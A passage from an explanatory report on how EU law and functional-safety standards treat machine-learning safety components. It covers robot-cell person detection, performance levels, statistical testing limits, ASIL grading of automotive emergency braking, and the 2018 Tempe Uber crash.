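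One of the excluded examples, a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines, bears on the boiler. The tool falls outside the class if the existing safety systems "remain independently operational", as McCann FitzGerald puts it. So for infrastructure, the European Commission gives real weight to an independent safeguard. In its chapter on products, by contrast, the Commission lists detecting worn parts as a possible safety function if neglecting the maintenance could hurt somebody, and says nothing general about independent safeguards. A boiler maker could cite the pipeline example in support of the flame guard, but that example comes from a chapter with a stricter test.

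The distinction between products and infrastructure also applies to cybersecurity. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission applies that exclusion only to infrastructure. In products, a cybersecurity component can pass the consequence test if its failure could endanger people or property. For example, an AI system that detects intruders in control networks may be a safety component in an internet-connected boiler, where an intruder could alter the gas valve. The same system is not a safety component when an electricity company uses it to protect a regional grid, even though a successful attack could cut the power to hospitals.

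The Commission's narrow reading for infrastructure is hard to reconcile with the new articles. Article 6(1a) applies throughout the Act, so the override in Article 6(1b) presumably does too. That override covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A system that balances a grid to save money could meet that description, although the draft would class it as optimisation. The Commission can defend its reading with recital 55, which specifically concerns infrastructure, but it would then be using a 2024 recital to limit a 2026 article.

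## A camera that stops a robot when a person comes near

One of the European Commission's clearest examples of a safety function is a camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell. Here the learned component can itself protect people, whereas in the boiler it only tuned the flame and a much simpler device protected the household.

Suppose a robot arm stacks heavy sacks on pallets in a factory hall, with no fence around it. A camera above the arm sends ten frames a second to a neural network that has learned from images to recognise people. When somebody comes within four metres, the system slows the arm. When they come closer than a calculated safe distance, it stops the arm. Workers walk in about ten times an hour to pick up fallen sacks. (The installation and its numbers are again invented.)

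### Which performance level the camera needs

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, bases the required performance level (PL) on the risk the machine would pose without the safety function, which depends on how badly it could hurt somebody, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way.

| Worst likely injury | Exposure | Person can probably avoid it | Person can hardly avoid it |
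| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

A loaded arm can crush a person, so the injury is serious. Ten visits an hour count as frequent, because the standard's rule of thumb draws the line at about one exposure every 15 minutes. The designer can argue that workers see the arm coming and have room to step back, which gives PL d. If the arm could pin somebody against a wall, the required level would be PL e, which allows a tenth of the failure rate. The designer can't argue that workers have time to escape because the arm slows at four metres, since that slowing is part of the protection whose level the table sets.

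ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, usually leads to the same answer. Its 2011 edition generally required PL d and a redundant structure in which no single fault disables the function, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition sets requirements for each function and allows lower levels for small, slow and weak robots. It also incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share space with people, which includes the method our camera uses, speed and separation monitoring. Under this method, the arm may move only while the nearest person is farther away than the distance the person and the arm could together cover before the arm stops.

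That distance depends on how fast the person and the arm move and how long the arm takes to stop. In this example, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 1.5, the camera and controller take 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.96 metres in those 0.6 seconds. The arm travels 0.30 metres before it starts braking and another 0.30 while braking. Adding 0.95 metres for an outstretched hand and measurement error gives a safe distance of 2.51 metres.

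Suppose the network sometimes mistakes a sack for a person, and the developers reduce false stops by requiring a detection in three consecutive frames. At ten frames a second this adds 0.2 seconds, in which the person and the arm close another 0.62 metres, so the safe distance grows to 3.13 metres. If nobody recalculates the distance, a software change meant to improve accuracy has made the cell dangerous.

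### Three million hours

PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose a manufacturer wants to demonstrate this by running the camera and waiting. If the true rate is λ failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To reject a rate of λ with 95 percent confidence, that chance has to be 5 percent or less, so λT has to be at least 3.0:

3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁶ per hour = 3,000,000 hours

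The test would take one camera about 340 years, or a thousand cameras 125 days, running continuously. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The target also covers the whole chain from the lens to the brakes, so only part of it applies to the camera. If that part is 3 in 10 million, the test takes ten million hours. Retraining the network produces a different detector, so strictly speaking the test has to start again.

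Counting operating hours understates the testing needed, because an hour in which nobody approaches the robot tests only the hardware. If people approach ten times an hour, one dangerous failure in a million hours means one missed person in ten million visits. The manufacturer needs 30 million visits without a miss to show that the camera achieves this rate.

Manufacturers have plenty of recorded video, but counting each frame as a separate trial overstates the evidence, because consecutive frames show the same worker in the same clothes under the same lamp. Ten million frames without an error would support a claim of at most 3 errors in ten million if the frames were independent. If a visit lasts nine seconds, it produces 90 frames. Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (90 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between frames of one visit. With ρ at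 0.9, the ten million frames are equivalent to about 123,000 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 80 times higher. The visits are not independent of each other either, because the same forty people make them.

Treating frames as independent also makes the detector look more reliable than it is. Under that assumption, a network that misses a person in 1 frame out of 100 would miss them in ten consecutive frames only once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a network that fails to recognise a kneeling worker in one frame will probably fail in the next one too.

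Rare situations cause most of the trouble. Suppose one visit in 100,000 involves a worker in a grey raincoat crouching behind a sack, and the network misses half of these. That is 5 misses per million visits. At our ten visits an hour, it is 5 misses in 100,000 hours, which is 50 times the limit for PL d. Yet a trial of 10,000 hours has a 61 percent chance of showing no such miss.

### What assessors accept instead

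Ordinary safety equipment doesn't go through millions of test hours either. Under ISO 13849, engineers calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the parts, the redundancy between them, the share of faults that self-tests find and the chance that one cause disables both channels. They control design mistakes through the development process. The calculated rate covers hardware failures but not performance insufficiencies, such as a working camera failing to recognise a person in view. A camera could therefore have flawless PL d electronics and still miss people regularly.

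IEC 61496, the standard for devices that sense people without contact, specifies worst-case test objects for conventional sensors. A safety laser scanner, for example, has to detect a very dark cylinder that reflects only about 2 percent of the light. A scanner that detects this cylinder at four metres will also detect a lighter one, because the lighter one reflects more light. The assessor therefore needs only a few hard tests.

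The assessor has no such guarantee with a neural network. A network that recognises a person in black may miss a person in yellow, and nobody can say which person would be hardest for it to recognise. This seems to me the main technical obstacle to certifying a learned detector. It is a larger obstacle than the three million hours, because a good argument about the worst case would make the hours unnecessary.

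Assessors can make the problem easier by limiting the conditions. A manufacturer can fix the camera's height and angle, specify the lighting, and test each combination of posture, clothing and distance separately, so that a million tests on upright workers can't stand in for tests on crouching ones. Some employers already go further with conventional devices. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a trade union researcher pointed out that some workers had to wear special "detectable" clothing for the equipment to detect them. This makes detection easier, but it also makes workers' safety depend on remembering to wear the clothing.

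Certified cameras for robot cells exist. The German firm Pilz began selling one, SafetyEYE, in the 2000s for functions up to PL d. It checks whether anything has entered a marked space, without having to recognize people. A learned detector is attractive because it can ignore a pallet and stop only for people. In April 2025 the European standards bodies' rapporteur for machinery told the expert group that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be in use in many machines, and that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

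### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety that treated the boiler's controller as an indirect influence, is the closest thing to a common method. It classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology. It calls the roles usage levels, and the robot cell has an example of each.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
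| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide what the safety function does | A network decides whether to stop the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make that decision | A network checks whether the lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, and can shape the safety function's decisions | An AI tool generates the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without that influence | An AI tool suggests test images |
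| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the arm early, so a separate scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network counts sacks |

The technology classes run from I to III. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards, as they might with a small model whose few parameters a reviewer can inspect. Deep learning systems, including the boiler's controller, are expected to fall into Class II or III. A system is in Class II if engineers can identify the properties it needs, such as robustness to changed lighting, and find methods to establish that it has them. If they can't, it is in Class III. The class depends on the application as well as the algorithm, so the same network could be Class II in a hall with fixed lighting and Class III on an outdoor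 building site.

Our camera is at level A1, the most demanding, and could reach Class II at best. For such systems, the report suggests measures such as a supervisor that keeps the equipment within fixed limits, a second channel that works on a different principle, and a simpler backup function. With these measures, less of the proof of safety depends on the network.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. The change from technical report to technical specification matters to manufacturers because a specification, unlike a report, can set requirements that an assessor can check.

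Until then, the easiest design keeps a certified laser scanner for the PL d stop and uses the camera to slow the arm early. If the network misses somebody, the scanner still stops the arm in time, and the factory loses only some production. This works as long as the network can trigger extra stops but cannot cancel the scanner's. Factories will want to let the camera overrule the scanner when the camera recognises a pallet truck, because that avoids the most stops. But then the arm may not stop for a person whom the network mistakes for a truck, so the camera's decision becomes part of the safety function and must also meet PL d.

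### What machinery law calls a safety component

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component is narrower than the AI Act's in almost every respect.

| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it need a safety purpose? | Yes | No, a dangerous failure is enough |
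| Must its failure endanger somebody? | Yes | Only if it has no safety purpose |
| Must the maker sell it separately? | Yes | No |
| Can the machine depend on it to run? | Only if an ordinary part could replace it | Yes |
| Does danger to property count? | No | Yes |

If a sensor company sells the camera as an add-on, the camera is a safety component under both the AI Act and machinery law. The robot would run without it, and a camera failure endangers people. If the robot's maker builds the same camera into the arm, it is a safety component under the AI Act only. Machinery law then treats it as part of the machine, and the maker must still ensure that the whole robot is safe.

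During the Omnibus negotiations, the German machine builders' association VDMA proposed adding the Machinery Regulation's condition to the AI Act, so that a part would count as a safety component only if the product could function without it or with a normal part in its place. The legislators did not adopt this. Under the proposal, a camera that only watches for people would have remained a safety component, but a maker could have argued that one which also guides the gripper is necessary for the robot to work. Combining protection more closely with ordinary control would, oddly, have weakened the case for regulating it.

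### Does a frozen model evolve?

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need special procedures. For products in Part A, a notified body must always take part. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirmed that manufacturers of Part B products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

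Two entries in Part A concern AI. Item 5 covers separately sold safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned components, including our camera, stop learning before they leave the factory, so whether these items cover them depends on whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving.

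Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks it does. It reads the rule as covering systems that acquired their behaviour adaptively, whenever that happened, including pre-trained networks and frozen reinforcement learning systems. Intertek sells assessments of this kind and gains from a wide reading, but its argument has support in the regulation itself. Article 6 puts dangerous products in Part A where harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain, and both conditions apply to a frozen person detector.

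The wording favours the narrow reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the legislators could have just written "machine learning". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French engineering reference, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. An earlier draft of the list covered software for safety functions "including AI systems" and did not mention evolving, which suggests that the legislators meant to narrow it. Under the regulation's general principles, manufacturers are also to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that they can foresee when it goes on sale, and a frozen model's behaviour has stopped evolving by then.

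The narrow reading is probably more faithful to the text but less suited to the risk, because a detector that misses a crouching worker is equally dangerous whether or not it is still learning. The practical consequences depend on how the manufacturer sells the camera.

| How the camera reaches the factory | If a frozen model is self-evolving | If it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a separate protective device | Part A, item 5: always a notified body | Part B, item 15: a notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything |
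| Built in by the robot's maker | Part A, item 6: always a notified body, for the embedded system | Apparently on neither list: the maker assesses it alone |

The dispute currently makes little difference for separate devices. Part B includes all protective devices designed to detect people, whatever their technology. In 2025, an industry representative asked whether manufacturers would be exempt if the standards were late, and the European Commission replied that manufacturers could not legally avoid the third-party assessment. No harmonised machinery standard covers learned detection, so the sensor company needs a notified body either way.

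The bottom row matters much more, since industrial robots as such are on neither list. On the narrow reading, a robot maker could build in a frozen detector and assess it without outside help. The robot would then probably not meet the AI Act's assessment condition either, so the detector would not be high-risk, even though it is plainly a safety component. The law could treat two identical cameras very differently because one was sold separately.

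Four associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials handling equipment signed the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). According to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, an account by the machine-safety software supplier IBF Solutions, they wanted items 5 and 6 to wait until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide had settled their meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. The associations dropped the AI request from their updated paper in early 2026 without giving a reason.

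The official guide does not yet answer this question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group approved draft chapters on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, but that the editorial group had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions. Items 5 and 6 start to apply on 20 January 2027, so manufacturers have a few weeks left and no official interpretation. Even when finished, the guide will not bind the courts.

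### What the notified body examines

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) include a ruling that, under item 6, a notified body assesses only the embedded system and not the complete machine. The Commission's expert group endorsed the ruling in November 2025. It follows the wording of item 6, which applies "in respect only of those systems", and it means that a robot maker does not have to certify an entire arm because of one camera.

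The safe distance of 2.51 metres depends on the arm as well as the camera. If the brakes wear and the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop instead of 0.4, the person walks another 0.64 metres and the arm travels another 0.30, so the distance should be 3.45 metres. The notified body could correctly approve a camera that triggers the stop at 2.51 metres, and the worker would still be too close. The ruling does not specify where the embedded system ends. An assessor who includes the stopping chain would catch this error, but one who looks only at the network and its computer would have to rely on the robot maker's figures.

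The assessor's criterion is also hard to apply. Annex III of the regulation requires that errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". Taken literally, this would rule out every learned detector, because all of them eventually miss someone. Under the annex's general principles, however, manufacturers must come as close as possible to any objective that the state of the art does not allow them to reach. Harmonised standards would normally define how close is close enough for a neural network.

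### The move to Section B

The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B, so the AI Act's own requirements no longer apply directly to a high-risk camera in a robot. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within two months. The new text must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight, as well as those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

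VDMA had asked for the move to Section B to avoid double regulation. According to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the association argued that the law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI, and that a second layer of rules would burden small and medium-sized firms.

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act did overlap. The regulation requires a self-evolving control system to record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer must be able to retrieve for a year. The AI Act also requires logging, with logs kept for at least six months. A robot maker would have had to reconcile the two logging duties, two sets of standards and two kinds of technical documentation for one camera.

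The overlap was smaller in the assessment itself. The notified bodies' 2025 guidance already allowed a machinery notified body to check the AI Act's requirements without a full designation under that Act, so the maker would not have needed two assessors. That guidance takes its wording from an AI Act article on Section A products, so it lost its basis for machinery when machinery moved out of that section. The industry has also published more figures for other rules than for these. The associations' updated paper, for example, estimated cybersecurity compliance costs at over one million euros per platform architecture.

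VDMA had also warned against a halfway solution, and recommended keeping the original provisions if legislators could not agree on a substantial simplification. The outcome was somewhere in between. If the Commission does what the law requires, a robot maker will face much the same duties in 2028, but in one regulation instead of two, which will be more convenient but hard to describe as deregulation.

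### The unions' objection

Ståhl and Romani object that machinery makers now have no AI-specific legal rules until the delegated act arrives, and that the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations". The gap lasts from 20 January 2027 to 2 August 2028, just over 18 months.

Most of that gap would exist even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for lifts, toys and other Section A products to 2 August 2028. Items 5 and 6 involve a notified body in assessing self-evolving safety systems from January 2027, more than a year and a half before the AI Act's requirements for lifts begin.

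The claim that the regulation has no AI-specific obligations is also too strong. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, record their safety decisions, and allow somebody to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must also prevent the machine from making dangerous changes to its own settings during a learning phase. But the regulation has no rules on declaring a detector's accuracy or on the quality of training data, which matters most for the worker in the grey raincoat. The ban on dangerous changes to settings applies to every control system, but it adds little for a frozen model because the model no longer changes itself. The other duties, and the notified body's role in assessing a built-in camera, depend on whether the system counts as "self-evolving". If frozen models do not count, the unions' description is nearly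 right for a camera that a robot maker builds in.

Their forklift example has a similar outcome. The AI fails to see a colleague, and no record exists to explain why. The regulation would require a record if the system is self-evolving, but manufacturers keep that data only to prove conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. The driver and the safety representative would therefore have no right to it under this provision.

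The unions' strongest argument is about the deadline. If the Commission is late with the delegated act, the AI Act's requirements will start to apply to lifts on 2 August 2028, but no equivalent requirements will start for robots. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems came three months late, and the machinery guide is also behind schedule. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards during the transition, which offers some continuity, but most of those standards are unfinished. Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace a missing one.

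Even if the Commission adopts the delegated act on time, workers may lose one protection in the transfer. Article 26 of the AI Act obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. That article no longer applies to machinery and is not among those the delegated act must reflect. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers, so an employer's duty does not fit naturally there. Without that duty, the workers who pick up fallen sacks would have to rely on national labour law, or on other EU rules about workplace safety, to learn that a neural network decides when the arm stops.

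## Perception and braking software in cars

Automatic emergency braking in a car does much the same job as the robot camera, often with a similar neural network, but the car has a driver. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes both the driver and the software into account when grading a braking function. The same network can therefore go from no grade to the highest one if the car has no driver.

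### Severity, exposure and control

Engineers begin with a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason, and pair it with a driving situation. They score each pair on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists the classes. The frequencies and percentages below come from the standard's guidance.

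| Score | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Control by the driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | 90 to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

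*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the three scores add up to the grade. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and 6 or less means QM. A zero on any scale also means QM, for example when nobody can get hurt. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, an airbag that inflates for no reason is typically ASIL D, failed brake lights are B, and the loss of both rear lights is A.

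The boiler's engineer had to choose a tolerable rate of harm, but ISO 26262 has no such step. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The paper points out that an unstated tolerable rate is built into the standard's scoring table and is the same for every product. A function that people use for more hours can get a higher grade for that reason alone, even if it drives more safely per hour than a human driver.

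### Two ways for emergency braking to go wrong

Since July 2024 the EU has required automatic emergency braking in all newly registered cars. In a typical design, radar finds an object ahead, a neural network decides from camera images whether it is a person, and the car brakes if a collision is imminent. The system can miss a pedestrian or brake when there is no obstacle.

If the software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, so severity is 3. A driver needs emergency braking for a pedestrian a few times a year at most, so exposure is 2. Engineers expect the driver to brake, so controllability is 1. The sum is 6, which is QM. An engineer who put exposure at 3 would get ASIL A.

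If the car brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind, severity is again 3. Exposure is 4 because drivers are in this situation on almost every motorway trip, and controllability is 3 because no driver can undo a full stop in time. The sum is 10, or ASIL D. Published analyses show the same pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system, rates the driver's ability to control the situation as high for a missed pedestrian and very low for "ghost braking". *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) gives ASIL D to unintended braking without anti-lock control when a person is driving the truck.

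The reasoning is that a grade measures the danger a malfunction adds. If emergency braking fails to activate, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, but ghost braking adds a danger that such a car doesn't have.

Assuming that 99 percent of drivers will brake seems wrong, because emergency braking matters only when the driver has already failed to do so. An engineer could instead score the situation as a pedestrian ahead of a distracted driver. Control would then be 3, but exposure would fall to 1 because this happens to most drivers less than once a year. The sum is 7, or ASIL A. Under either scoring, the system's failure to brake gets a low grade because the driver must also fail to brake.

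This asymmetry shapes the software. The requirements in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* allow the network to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to report a false pedestrian in at most 0.1 percent of images. The two figures have different denominators, but the tolerance for misses is clearly greater. The system also has a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, which prevents some ghost braking but causes more misses.

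Carmakers can also give the high grade to a limiter instead of the perception software. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. If it wrenched the wheel, no driver could control the car, so preventing this is rated ASIL D. A simple limit on the steering force prevents it without any knowledge of the road. The driver can correct errors within that limit, so the complex software that finds the lane usually stays at QM. The limiter has the same role as the boiler's flame guard. A limit on how hard or how long the car may brake works the same way.

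AI-based emergency braking in a car is a safety component under the AI Act, like the forklift's braking system, even if its maker has graded a missed pedestrian QM.

### The same network without a driver

The car industry numbers driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions. A US government study, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), found that the same hazard can have different ASILs at different levels of automation.

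Two of our pedestrian detector's scores rise. The control score rises to 3 because nobody is there to brake. The exposure score rises because the network, which used to act only during the driver's rare lapses, must now respond to every pedestrian in the car's path, and in a city there is one on almost every trip.

| Who brakes for pedestrians | Severity | Exposure | Control | Grade of a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
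| The driver, with the network as backup | 3 | 2 | 1 | QM |
| The network, with a supervising driver | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| The network alone | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

The rating in the middle row is the least stable. A maker who argues that any driver can handle the failure scores control as 0 and gets QM, while one who doubts that supervising drivers pay attention scores it as 2 and gets ASIL C.

### Splitting a requirement between channels

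Developing to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets designers assign one requirement to two channels, a method called decomposition. Two channels built to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement, as can a C with an A, or a D with a QM. The channels must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement alone. Two independent brake circuits that can each stop the car satisfy both conditions.

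Perception channels have trouble meeting the second condition, because every detector sometimes misses objects. Werling and colleagues therefore conclude that designers cannot lower the grade of any detector, even when several check each other. Three detectors that share an ASIL B requirement all stay at ASIL B.

Redundant detectors still make testing much easier. Werling and colleagues work through an example in which a car ahead swerves around a vehicle stuck between two lanes, and the automated car must stop. They assume this happens once in 50 hours of driving, one crash in ten is fatal, and the system may cause at most one such death in a billion hours. The system may therefore fail in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. Testing it as a whole would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving.

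Their design instead has camera, lidar and radar channels, and the car brakes when any two agree, so a false detection or a miss on one channel cannot by itself determine whether the car stops. With their method of estimating failure rates, about 2,450 encounters without a miss on any channel would be enough if the channels failed independently.

The safety argument now depends mostly on the channels failing independently. Suppose that something, such as thick spray from a lorry, defeats all three channels at once in one encounter out of 100,000. The system then fails at least 20 times more often than allowed, but 2,450 test encounters have a 98 percent chance of including no such case. Establishing independence through road tests alone would take about as many encounters as would have been needed without the redundancy.

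Two networks trained on similar data are particularly poor backups for each other. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of their misses coincide, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Their misses are likely to coincide when the same cars collected both sets of images in the same cities and the same people labelled them, because anything rare in one set is rare in the other. Using a different network architecture does not fill these gaps in the data.

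Werling and colleagues train each channel on a separate dataset and check the training tools for errors that could affect several channels. They also model causes outside the software. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance, so treating the two as independent would underestimate the risk.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers deviations from a specification that is assumed to be safe. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. The standard also calls for developers to fix every error they find, and Werling and colleagues argue that this cannot work for perception, because no detector finds every pedestrian in every condition.

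ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, from performance insufficiencies or from misuse that the manufacturer could foresee. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the design or restrict where it operates, and then test for conditions they have not thought of. They continue this work after the car goes on sale. The standard has no integrity levels, and the manufacturer must set an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more harm than human drivers do.

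The standard's own example is emergency braking, where the hazard is again unintended ("ghost") braking. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the limit in the example is that unintended braking must not happen more often than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. This limit is cautious because many unintended stops don't end in a crash.

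Abbaspour and colleagues use a hands-off driving feature to show that an event graded QM can still need further assessment. The feature is designed only for motorways. A learned component misclassifies a similar road nearby as a motorway, and the feature offers to steer. The driver accepts and lets go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262 they score this 2 + 2 + 2, which is QM, and add that the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. Under ISO 21448 the same event needs further assessment, because somebody could be hurt and not every driver would prevent it. The QM grade also depends on how rarely drivers meet such roads. If these roads were part of almost every drive, the sum would be 8, or ASIL B.

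Some argue that once an ISO 21448 analysis has produced a safety requirement for a learned component, developers should follow ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, whatever the ASIL. It covers the component's life cycle, from writing requirements and assembling data to monitoring cars on the road and approving a retrained model. ISO left hazard analysis out of the specification and set no general failure rates, because AI uses in cars vary too much, so each project has to build its own argument that its component is safe enough.

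Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements show how difficult this is. Their motorway detector must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counted as a classification, the 99 percent requirement would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other requirement allows one. Even one error in ten hours, at 100 kilometres per hour, is a thousand times more frequent than their example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. So at most one error in a thousand may lead to such an event, and the developers have to show this by testing.

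Werling and colleagues criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the safety target for the whole car into a target for the AI component, a step they consider the hard part from Level 3 upwards. They also object that it recommends the same methods at every integrity level, so the list for an ASIL D network is no stricter than the list for an ASIL A one.

### The Tempe crash

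On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

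| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path across the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
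| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds, gentle slowing planned |

The car detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. The changes in classification were so harmful because the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new, stationary object. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

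Uber deliberately designed the software to delay braking for one second if avoiding a collision needed harder braking than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about cars behind. In the previous 18 months, its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, although the NTSB does not link these to false braking. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If a collision was unavoidable when the delay ended, the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

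The lost second mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the software was tracking the woman and predicting the wrong path. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the suppression began, and it hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). Immediate braking at the software's maximum would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour, but another limit, on how quickly braking could build up, would have kept it at about 35. Both estimates ignore delays in the brakes.

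The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, slowing the car gave her time to get across, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 miles per hour. This is strong evidence that the system would have helped, but Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at 43 miles per hour, the top of the system's design range for pedestrians.

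It is hard to say which part was the safety component. Volvo's emergency braking had the clearest safety purpose, but it was off. Under the EU's current definition, which did not apply in Arizona in 2018, the software that classified the woman would qualify because its failure endangered people. So would the rule that discarded her earlier positions and the rule that delayed the braking, at least as parts of the same system. Programmers appear to have written both rules by hand, so better training data alone would not have removed them.

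If Uber's software failed, the only independent safeguard was the operator. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. Uber's design depended on the assumption behind a control score of 1, that the person in the seat will brake. People supervising a machine that nearly always works stop watching it, which the NTSB calls automation complacency, so this assumption gets weaker as the software improves. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, preserved the tracking history of reclassified objects and allowed hard braking to soften an impact.

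### Investigations since 2025

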